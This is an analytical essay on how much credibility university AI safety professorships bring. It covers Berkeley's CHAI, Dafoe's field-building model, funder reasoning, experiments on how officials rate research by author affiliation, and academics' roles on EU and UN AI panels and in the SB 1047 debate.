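# Academic credibility as a return on university AI safety posts

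## What a university safety post can return besides papers

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for example from systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. People work on it in AI companies, non-profit institutes, government bodies and universities. Safety faculty are tenured or tenure-track professors whose main research is on preventing such harm.

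Professors whose main research is AI safety have only recently become a recognisable group. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened in 2016. One of its doctoral students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepted an assistant professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from autumn 2021. In the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which a major university had hired someone whose job talk centred on misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want. It isn't always clear who belongs to the group. Jaime Fisac, another of the centre's alumni, became an assistant professor at Princeton, and by Russell's count 12 of the 21 papers Fisac had written since July 2016 bore directly on the centre's goals. He narrowly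 qualifies if "main research" means more than half.

### Research, students and credibility

A university safety post can bring three kinds of return. One is the research return, the value of the papers, methods and findings it produces. At Berkeley, the central result is a mathematical model of a machine that is unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Russell and his colleagues showed that such a machine will let people switch it off unless it wrongly concludes that it already knows their preferences. The post also trains students. The Berkeley centre had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2020, and a record six joined that autumn.

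A post can also bring a credibility return, which is the value of being believed, invited or imitated because of the post, excluding the papers and students. Russell lists the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the US National Intelligence Council among those he has advised directly. If such a body listens to a warning partly because the person giving it is a Berkeley professor who runs a centre on the subject, the value of that extra attention is part of the credibility return, while the analysis behind the warning counts as research. Funders have at least rough ways of counting papers and students, but how much the credibility is worth is much less clear.

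Legitimacy here means the acceptance of a subject as a proper one for serious researchers and officials to work on, whereas credibility belongs to a person or an institution. A doctoral student benefits from the legitimacy of AI safety if she can write "risk of human extinction" in a grant proposal without embarrassing her supervisor, even if nobody has heard of her. Russell names "legitimacy building" as one of his centre's goals. He thinks researchers who are open about wanting to reduce risk make it easier for others to engage with the topic, publish on it and write proposals about it. For the same reason, his group sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences in machine learning and robotics, and he believes those papers helped make safety a respectable field. He may be right, but he was writing about his own centre and offered no measure of the field's respectability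 before and after.

Two further terms separate the post from its holder. The person effect is the credibility that someone would have without the university post. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a winner of the Turing Award, wrote that Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert" to its concerns, and he added a reason: "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use. Authority of that sort would presumably have followed him into a company or a think tank, so Pearl's conversion looks mostly like a person effect. (It is also an endorsement of a book, a genre in which people are seldom lukewarm.)

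The position effect is the credibility that comes from holding the post. Hadfield-Menell planned to spend the year before MIT as a research scientist at Facebook. A legislator's office that would not have thought to call him at Facebook might call him once he is a professor. He knows much the same things in both years, so the call is due to the position effect. A donor who pays for a professorship buys only the position effect, since the person effect was already there.

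### Dafoe's two-stage model

The most explicit argument that research matters for more than its written results comes from the neighbouring field of AI governance, which studies how institutions and decision-makers can best handle the arrival of advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, proposed a simple two-stage model in *AI Governance* (2020).

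In the first stage, research builds up assets. In the second, which may come many years later, those assets help someone make an important decision well. That person could be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. Dafoe's list of assets begins with the usual results of research, technical solutions and strategic insights. It also includes a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and "credibility, authority, and connections for those experts".

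On this model an asset has no value until a decision draws on it, which is useful to remember when reading accounts of academic influence. Russell reports that the centre's senior researchers gave hundreds of talks on its themes in four years, and he takes the frequency and level of the invitations as a sign that the AI community was hearing the message. The invitations are decent evidence that the asset exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone decided differently because of it.

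Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing research. In the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific important questions. This suits applied work on a well-defined problem, and his example is research towards a COVID-19 vaccine, where the goal is a usable vaccine. He thinks the product model is common partly because researchers have reason to perpetuate it, since a concrete story about results helps win grants and careers depend heavily on publications. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from the expertise, authority and networks that develop around the research.

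Dafoe argues for the field-building model in governance because answers are hard to write down in advance. He predicts that any plan for international control of AI drawn up many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, because too much depends on particulars that nobody can foresee. He compares the problem to the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to think ahead about them, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining between Washington and Moscow, technical details and the temperaments of a few men. The most serious proposal for control, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. Dafoe concludes that experts must have trusted access to those in power before their expertise is needed.

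The analogy is better evidence for the value of having experts who are believed than for the value of university posts. Bush and Oppenheimer had both been professors, but they had access in 1945 mainly because they had run wartime research for the government. Dafoe's own career suggests something similar. He later left for Google DeepMind, which gave him closer access to the company, and he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that "to be most impactful, it helps to be inside the company". Yet his standing outside the company had already allowed him to advise two of its founders informally, and he thought this advice had a lot of potential impact.

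### How far the 80% estimate reaches

Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. His estimate is about governance research, and it does not support the conclusion that safety professors' credibility is worth four times as much as their papers.

Dafoe's estimate of the written product's share of the value of governance research is his own judgement. He didn't base it on a survey or dataset, and he hedged it with "perhaps". It covers governance research in general rather than university posts specifically. For technical AI safety, which most of the Berkeley centre's researchers work on, he thought the written product accounted for a larger share of the value, though still less than half.

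More important for the present question, the 80% covers a good deal besides credibility. Dafoe names five kinds of asset:

- diverse expertise brought to bear on the problem
- greater competence among the researchers themselves
- intellectual authority and prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risk
- a larger field, with wider networks and better routes into it
- the screening, training and placing of junior researchers

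Authority and prestige are credibility in the sense used here, and some of the networks might count too, but training plainly does not. Dafoe doesn't break down the value by heading. If the written product is worth 20% of the total, credibility is worth more only if it makes up over a quarter of the remaining 80%. An even split across the five headings would give each of them 16%, slightly less than the papers. In technical safety, if the product's share is 40%, which fits Dafoe's "less than half", credibility would have to make up more than two-thirds of the rest. One can therefore accept Dafoe's estimate in full and still believe that the research return is larger than the credibility return.

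He also didn't treat the share as fixed. He noted that the product model becomes more apt as particular problems become clear and urgent and demand a written solution. His extreme case was drafting a constitution for an important new institution, and even there he expected the experts' unwritten knowledge to matter. If this is right, the relative value of credibility should fall as the big decisions get closer, which counts against recommending it as the return to seek when time is short.

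Dafoe also remarked that the best way to earn the other assets may still be to produce good research. He compared this to government funding of basic science, where panels award fellowships and grants mainly on the merits of the proposed research, while governments justify the spending by its by-products, such as a national stock of expertise and new businesses. Russell's strategy of aiming for selective conferences follows the same logic, since the papers were meant to deliver both findings and respectability. Research and credibility are therefore hard to separate in practice. A professor who neglected research to cultivate officials might soon have little credibility with them, and when a well-regarded professor persuades an official, the papers deserve some of the credit.

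### A funder's reasoning: the Berkeley grant of 2016

At least one large funder was thinking about building the field four years before Dafoe's essay. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's centre.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting the centre covered all three returns. It expected the centre to make it much easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it. It thought that people already in the field might spend more time on the topic and do better work. It also hoped that "a well-funded academic center at a major university" would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI as a whole, which is an argument from legitimacy. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and its impression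 was that successful efforts very commonly included new academic centres. It also wanted to support Russell himself, whom it saw as unusually focused on these risks for a senior mainstream academic and well regarded throughout the field. It did not say how much weight each reason carried.

The grant paid for a centre, and Russell was already a professor with a named chair. The case is therefore more direct evidence of what an institution adds to an established professor than of what a professorship adds to a researcher who lacks one. The money probably affected whether the centre existed, because Russell's other funding was mostly committed and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new support.

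Open Philanthropy had recently begun to record numerical forecasts alongside its grants so that it could check its judgement later. For Berkeley, it gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisers would consider it to have "a reasonably good reputation in the field". Because both conditions had to be met, the funder must have put the chance of a good reputation at 50% or more, and possibly much higher. The reputational condition required the good opinion of only one adviser, but the spending condition was harder to meet. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, and Russell expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in the first year if the centre was fully funded.

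Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the outcome. Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) gives only totals for the organisation's record: of 2,850 predictions, staff had scored 743 by March 2022, 382 as true and 361 as false. This nearly even split does not help in guessing how a 50% forecast turned out. Staff usually scored predictions when a grant came up for renewal, and typically scored their own, which Prieto acknowledged as a source of bias. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended renewing the Berkeley grant in January 2021, with a further $11,955,246 over five years. The short announcement gave the purpose as expanding research and student training, and did not mention reputation or the forecast. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, since it more than doubled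 its support, but it is unclear which of the returns it was satisfied with.

A second adviser to donors, Founders Pledge, made the same argument more openly. Its *Center for Human-Compatible AI* says that because the safety of advanced AI is a controversial topic, the centre's ability to lend it academic legitimacy is "likely to be especially valuable". Founders Pledge drew on the expertise and background research of current and former Open Philanthropy staff, so its view is not independent support. The two cases show that funders have taken the credibility return seriously, but neither funder measured it.

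Anyone justifying university posts mainly by the credibility they bring would need to argue that the credibility return is larger than the research return, that it arrives faster, and that valuations of academic talent leave it out. The last claim particularly concerns valuations that discount future benefits by the chance that AI able to match people at most intellectual work will already have arrived by then. Each claim can be true without the others. A modest return that comes quickly could matter more than a large one that comes too late, and if the valuations already include credibility, its size and speed give no reason to revise them.

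## How officials judge research that carries a university's name

One way to test how much a university post adds to a researcher's credibility with officials is to show officials the same research under different names and see whether their opinion changes. The best experiments of this kind used research on wages and taxes, not AI, so applying their results to safety faculty takes some care.

### Switching the names in British Columbia

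Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, ran such an experiment in the province's public service and published it in a journal in 2017. His subjects were policy analysts, who read outside research and brief senior civil servants and ministers on it. As he explained in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, they read excerpts from real studies by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. The studies covered the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income to lower their tax. The analysts rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half of them saw the true authors. The other half saw the same text with the authors switched at random, so any systematic difference between the two groups' ratings had to come from the name.

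One excerpt came from a study of the effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Analysts who saw it under the institute's name gave it the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage research. When Doberstein attributed the same excerpt to University of Toronto academics, the odds of an analyst choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300%. A paper by Toronto economists rated very highly under their own names, but the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when Doberstein attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-of-centre think tank.

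A 300% rise in odds means a smaller percentage rise in the share of analysts who call a paper credible. Suppose that 30% of analysts would have called the Fraser excerpt very or somewhat credible under its own name. Multiplying the odds by four brings that share to about 63%. If 80% would have called the Toronto paper credible, cutting the odds by 68% leaves about 56%. These starting shares are illustrative, but on any plausible figures the name alone moved a good many analysts from one half of the scale to the other. Doberstein picked out these two cases for general readers. He described the differences as "at times extraordinarily large", which suggests that many were smaller.

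Across all the excerpts, analysts rated academic research the most credible, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress. Doberstein repeated the experiment with analysts in three more provinces, Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland (UBC Okanagan News, *Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016). The published replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), used a larger sample and further randomisation, and corroborated the original findings. In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), Doberstein reports that 701 analysts from the four provincial governments took part in all, and he describes a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for the others. A replication by the same researcher with much the same materials is weaker support than one by a rival team, but it makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke of one province.

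The design is close to ideal for measuring what a post adds. The switched label listed the authors as working at a university, while the text, and the skill that went into it, stayed the same. The difference is therefore a position effect with almost no person effect mixed in. But this is the effect for authors the reader doesn't know. An official who has already heard of Stuart Russell has other reasons to believe him, so the word "Berkeley" presumably adds less. On this evidence, a post should add most for someone like a new assistant professor, whom officials haven't heard of.

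### Bonus for the university or penalty for the think tank?

Both groups of analysts saw an author's name on everything they read. The ratings therefore measure the difference in credibility between a university and a think tank, but not between either one and an unsigned report. This matters for AI safety because the think tanks in Doberstein's two published examples have well-known politics, and the replication confirmed that analysts found sources much less credible when they saw them as ideological. Doberstein set apart the "handful of think tanks with no obvious ideological bent".

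A safety researcher without a professorship would rarely work for a think tank like the Fraser Institute. They would usually work for an AI company or a non-profit research institute, and a nonpartisan institute might suffer little of the credibility penalty. Jacobsen, in *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, similarly found that American voters responded to policy analysis of every kind, but most strongly to analysis from nonpartisan organisations. If readers trust research more when its source has no agenda, a donor could buy some of the credibility of a university post by funding a careful independent institute.

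Evidence from Finland helps to separate a bonus for universities from a penalty for think tanks, though it concerns citizens and not officials. In February and March 2025, researchers there showed 2,546 members of an online panel two invented scenarios, each randomly attributed to a university research group, a think tank or the Finnish government. In one scenario, the source published a report on inflation, climate change or immigration. The university's name earned a bonus here, as people rated the report about 8 points more likely to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, when it came from university researchers than when it came from the government. A think tank's report scored about 2 points below the government's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

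The Finns also rated how desirable it would be for the government to change policy because of the report. The university's name raised these ratings by 3 points, less than it raised belief in the report, while the think tank's name lowered them by 7.5. As in Canada, the think tank label had some negative political associations, since many Finnish think tanks have visible ties to parties or interest groups.

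The university's name raised a report's perceived accuracy by 12.8 points when the subject was inflation, but by only 6.8 for immigration and 5.3 for climate change, which divide Finns more sharply. The name added nearly 8 points less when the report supported what people already thought. This is mildly encouraging for safety faculty, who often have unwelcome things to tell a government counting on AI for growth.

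The other Finnish scenario was a proposal to ban lawful demonstrations. University backing raised its acceptability by 4.5 points, from a very low level, but made no detectable difference to how much support people expected it to have among Finns in general. An academic name can evidently make even a bad proposal slightly more acceptable. Doberstein's related worry was that analysts were in effect "giving academics a free pass". If credibility comes from a free pass, its value depends on the quality of the advice.

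### Who gets a reply

Research has to reach officials before they can rate it. Field experiments are better than surveys at measuring whether it does, because officials who don't know they are in a study have no reason to be polite.

*Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, by Guedes-Neto, describes how researchers invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to train on a website that summarised hundreds of randomised trials. Every invitation came from academic researchers, so the study can't show whether officials prefer academics to other messengers. Some invitations came from American researchers and others from local ones, and some mentioned that colleagues in the same ministry had already shown interest. Officials in Peru responded more to the Americans, while those in India and Tanzania did not. Hearing that colleagues were interested made officials less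 keen, perhaps because one trained colleague in a ministry seemed enough.

The Peruvian part is the most informative, and Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018) describe it in detail in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*. The messengers were six to eight students from Brigham Young University in Utah and a similar number of Peruvian students with comparable qualifications. Officials replied positively to 13.9% of the Americans' approaches and 6.4% of the Peruvians'. The gap was smaller for meetings, which resulted from 7.2% of the Americans' approaches and 4.3% of the Peruvians'. Hawkins and colleagues expected the Americans to do better partly because of the reputation of American universities and science, but their experiment can't separate that from other advantages of being American. With so few messengers on each side, some of the gap may also come from differences between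 the individual students.

The lack of an effect in India and Tanzania is hard to interpret because the teams there had to contact officials by phone or in person, often in the local language. This put the Americans at a disadvantage unrelated to their standing, so Hawkins and colleagues left both countries out of their analysis.

The Peruvian study also shows that officials can rate academic research highly and still rarely make time for it. In surveys that accompanied the research, officials ranked academic studies first among sources of information. Yet even the more successful group of messengers, who offered a free demonstration of such studies, got a meeting from only about one in fourteen approaches. These were cold emails from students, and a professor with a named chair would presumably do better.

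Only one of the experiments on officials dealt with AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices about AI policy and a forthcoming webinar. Some emails offered expert information, with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the competition between the United States and China. A control group received only a description of the think tank. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. They treat the two approaches as equally effective.

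The same think tank sent every email, so the result doesn't show whether a professor's name would have added anything. It does limit how far expertise can be claimed as a way of getting attention. A good story did as well as technical information, although policy professionals often assume that legislators facing a technical subject want technical information above all. Safety professors can tell stories, but so can journalists and campaigners. Clicking a link also doesn't mean trusting what it says. Legislators may well open an email because of a story and then decide whether to believe it based on who sent it, but the experiment did not test that second step.

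Schiff and Schiff (2024) also report, in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, as did legislators from states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Both results might help a professor decide where to spend time. However, they date from late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and fewer states are now without AI laws.

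### From a high rating to a decision

Doberstein's analysts rated academic research highest, but *Scholarly citations in Canadian policy documents* (2025) gives little sign that their governments use it heavily. Provinces and territories, the level of government where the analysts worked, seldom cite scholarly research in their policy documents and do so less than they used to, whereas around 35% of federal documents cite some. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since an analyst may rely on a paper in a confidential briefing and never cite it.

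One explanation is that officials care about many things besides who wrote the research. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of invented programme evaluations and asked which programme they would recommend. The evaluations varied at random on 15 dimensions. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. A favourable political context added 8.9 points compared with an unfavourable one. The evaluation method made little difference, with a randomised experiment adding only 2.2 points compared with a focus group, which was not statistically significant.

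Spohn and colleagues did not vary the authors' affiliation, so the effect of a university's name can't be compared with the 28 points. But their results suggest two opposite conclusions about it. The name might matter much less among 15 competing considerations than in Doberstein's experiment, where it was the only thing that changed and readers had little else to rely on. On the other hand, officials who pay so little attention to method must be judging quality by something else, and Spohn and colleagues found that a large effect made the same evaluation seem more rigorous. Research on catastrophic AI risk usually has no such effect to report, because the harm has not happened. Officials who can't judge by the size of the result may rely on the source instead. If so, a university's name could matter more in AI safety than in housing policy, though this is a guess that none of these experiments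 tested.

In another experiment, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to have policymakers choose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, which is more than most programmes achieve. They would accept one 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from an impact evaluation in the same country. The local expert need not have been a professor, but choosing between programmes, even hypothetical ones, is closer to a real decision than rating credibility is. The result also suggests that being local matters, so a professor at a state university may have more influence on that state's legislature than a more famous one across the country, despite the Americans' success in Peru.

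In two studies, legislators also took cues from better-informed colleagues when making real decisions. Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills and found that they became more likely to cosponsor those bills, as did the legislators who shared an office with them. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* discusses this result alongside a study of Congress by Christian Fong of the University of Michigan, which found that when members moved to a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects.

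This makes it harder to generalize from analysts to the politicians they serve. An analyst's job is to sort through reports, so judging them by the author's employer saves work, but a politician may never see the author's name. If legislators rely on better-informed colleagues, a professor's credibility reaches most of them second-hand, through the few who follow the subject closely. Rutgers (2024) describes a project built on this idea, which aims to share research through state legislators with a scientific or technical education, whom colleagues already trust on such matters. A safety professor who convinced one of these legislators might influence a whole committee, but partly because of the legislator's own standing.

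### When the university is not neutral ground

The bonus in Doberstein's experiment depended on analysts seeing universities as more disinterested than think tanks. He collected his data about a decade ago, in the civil services of four Canadian provinces, and a Republican legislator's office in 2026 may not share that view. An official who sees universities as political opponents would have reason to discount a professor's report, just as the analysts discounted the Fraser Institute's. So even if Doberstein is right about how readers judge sources, some offices might trust universities less than think tanks.

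The size of that group in AI policy is uncertain. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, report that documents from Congress and from think tanks differ by political side in how they cite science, so a single average should not be applied to both parties. The sample of local officials in *What policymakers want* is little help, since about 72% were Democrats or leaned that way and only 17% were Republicans. The Schiffs found in 2021 that legislators of both parties responded equally to economic and ethical arguments about AI. But Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, write that early American AI policymaking only "appeared bipartisan", and they examine how partisan triggers can divide legislators over a new issue. If AI safety becomes as polarized as climate change, the Finnish figures suggest that a university's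 name will still help, but perhaps half as much as it does on a less contentious subject.

Professors can also damage the credibility that their university position gives them. In online experiments, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented profiles of academics whose social media posts leaned left, right or neither way. They found the neutral academics most credible, and the more strongly the posts leaned either way, the less credible the academics seemed. Arguing for AI regulation is not the same as supporting a party, but readers may miss the difference if one party takes up the cause. Safety faculty who want officials to use their warnings would then have to choose between campaigning hard and keeping the appearance of neutrality that made their warnings persuasive.

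Many safety researchers care most about how a university compares with an AI company, but none of these experiments included a company scientist. Sources with an obvious interest lost credibility, which suggests that a company's scientists would be somewhat less credible when they say that a product is safe. Working for the company might hurt their credibility little, or even help it, when they say that a product is dangerous, because they would be speaking against their employer's interest. They also know things about unreleased systems that a professor can't know, so an official deciding how to respond to a new model might reasonably call the company first, even while trusting the professor more.

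## Professors in hearings, expert panels and drafting groups

An official gives up nothing by rating a paper as credible, but gives up some control by appointing its author to an expert panel or letting them draft part of a rule. Official appointments are therefore a stricter test of credibility than Doberstein's experiment with switched names, and they also concern AI itself. However, they are limited as evidence because governments don't choose appointees at random, and a professor may get a seat for reasons unrelated to the university.

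A professor's credibility changes what a government does in four steps. The professor must be eligible to serve under an official body's rules, whoever chooses the members must invite them, and they must write or edit the resulting report, code or law. Then an official, a legislature or a company must do something it would not otherwise have done. Rules, membership lists and author lists are public, so it is fairly easy to see whether a professor completed the first three steps. Whether a decision changed usually has to be inferred, but on Dafoe's model that is the step at which credibility has its impact.

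### Who may serve

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to meet this condition from the day they applied. Applicants also had to declare their jobs and consultancies of the past five years, and any research support that they or their institution had received from organisations with an interest in the panel's work.

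These rules favour professors over company staff, since a researcher employed by OpenAI or Google DeepMind can't serve at all. They don't favour professors over everyone else. A professor with a consulting contract may be ineligible too, and the call asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience and proven scientific impact, but not for a university post. Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the independent safety organisations FAR.AI and Apollo Research, both have seats. (Gleave took his doctorate at Russell's centre in Berkeley, so a university post may have helped to produce this panel member, but that belongs with the return from training students.)

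Most of the 60 members nonetheless work in academia, according to the European Commission. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. He is a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and has long worked on catastrophic risk. The University of Cambridge reports that two more of the centre's academics and two of its former members also joined, so people with ties to the centre hold five of the 60 seats. ELLIS, a network of European machine learning researchers, says ten of its members are on the panel.

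At least four-fifths of the members must also be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which limits how much an academic post can help anyone else. At most 12 members can come from other countries, and 11 currently do, including two Americans. The rule is based on nationality, not place of work, so a European with a chair at Berkeley could still apply as a European.

A comparison with the United Nations suggests that professors would do well even without a ban on company staff. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 people to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that members must disclose interests that could create a conflict, but that employees of AI companies may serve. The panel includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Yet about 28 of the 40 members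 (70%) give a university post in their biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. That count is slightly generous because it includes Silvio Savarese, who is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a Stanford professor, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate who is also a professor at Columbia.

Even so, the list doesn't show how much a university post helped. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, but the United Nations doesn't give their occupations. If 70% of the applicants held university posts, such a post gave them no advantage, but if only 30% did, academics were more than five times as likely as other applicants to get a seat.

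Few of these academics are safety faculty. The UN panel includes a specialist in children's digital rights, a physicist who studies space radiation and several experts in language technology. Governments evidently like to appoint professors to AI panels, but the holder of a donor-funded chair in AI safety will compete for these seats with professors from every other part of the field.

### Who holds the pen

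A professor on an expert panel may have little power alone. The EU panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the Union, only if a majority of its members vote for it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A member who wants the Commission to demand information from a company must be leading one of the panel's tasks and have the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office may still refuse.

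The panel is also very new. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. An AI safety academic chaired a special meeting on 9 October about three of the field's central subjects: incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Academics have clearly been invited to advise, but it is too early to trace any decision to the panel's advice.

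The UN panel's main task is to write an annual scientific report. It has no power to set rules or recommend particular policies. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's appointment, and that the Assembly heard an objection that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. A government that thinks the panel shouldn't exist is unlikely to change its policies because a professor co-chairs it.

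Academics played a more consequential role in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act on transparency, copyright and safety. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and draft the code. Nine of the 13 had some university affiliation, but only four were professors, according to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*. One of the four professors, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

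Professors held three of the five chairs and only one of the eight vice-chairs. With such small numbers this could be chance, but a professorship may help more with becoming a chair than with being appointed at all. Two of the vice-chairs, Anka Reuel at Stanford and Nitarshan Rajkumar at Cambridge, were still doctoral students. Rajkumar had already advised the British science secretary and co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on companies' internal governance, had a fellowship at Stanford, but Euronews (2024) introduced her first as a former member of the European Parliament. Government experience seems to have helped some of the experts as much as a professorship would have.

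The experts finished the code in July 2025, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and signing it reduces their paperwork. This comes close to changing a decision, because the Act already obliged companies to address serious risks and the 13 experts settled part of how they would do so. The public record doesn't separate the professors' contribution from that of their nine colleagues, or from what companies asked for in the consultation.

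Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Over 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. Governments rarely give outsiders more control over a text. But the report summarises evidence and leaves policy to others, so it can change a decision only if someone else uses it.

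Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU panel. When one person holds so many positions, counting the official bodies led by professors overstates how many professors have influence. Others hold more than one position too. Four of the 13 people who led work on the Code of Practice later joined the EU panel. One invitation may lead to another, or officials may keep finding the same people best qualified. Either way, a newly appointed safety professor can't expect the invitations Bengio gets, however much of Bengio's authority comes from his post.

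### SB 1047 and the professors on both sides

Eminent academics openly disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to publish safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm.

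In August 2024 Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and the Harvard legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill. The same week, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom, argued against it in *Fortune*. She thought it would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models and hurt universities and small companies more than the technology giants. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour, so politicians on either side could cite a winner who agreed with them.

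Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li in opposing the bill. Pelosi presented her as California's leading AI academic, although Li had recently founded an AI company, World Labs, and would have had trouble meeting the EU's independence rule.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Tech Policy Press reports that he also feared a law covering only the most advanced models could give the public "a false sense of security".

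Those were not Li's main objections, and she was far from alone in opposing the bill, which had become "target No. 1 for Silicon Valley lobbyists", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Li may have mattered because she gave politicians a respectable reason to oppose a bill that powerful companies disliked, but Newsom might well have vetoed it without her. The result for the bill's supporters is clearer, because Newsom vetoed it even though they included Russell, who is as good an example of safety faculty as there is, and two Turing Award winners. They may have helped the bill pass the legislature.

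Academics had already disagreed in public about the more basic question of whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023 several hundred researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that it should be, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that they were not convinced. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, Jeremy Howard co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. An official could not easily dismiss them as uninformed or as industry spokesmen.

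Lazar and colleagues argued that people misusing AI would cause serious harm long before any system went rogue. If the signatories believed that current models or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed the danger was a long way off, in which case inequality, concentrated power and the harm AI was already doing deserved more attention. They also suspected that the regulations the company leaders proposed would entrench the companies' power.

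The second half of that dilemma depends on the danger being distant. It has weakened since then, because an official EU panel now meets to discuss actual incidents of lost control, though these are still far less severe than extinction. The suspicion that companies will shape regulation to suit themselves doesn't depend on when the danger arrives.

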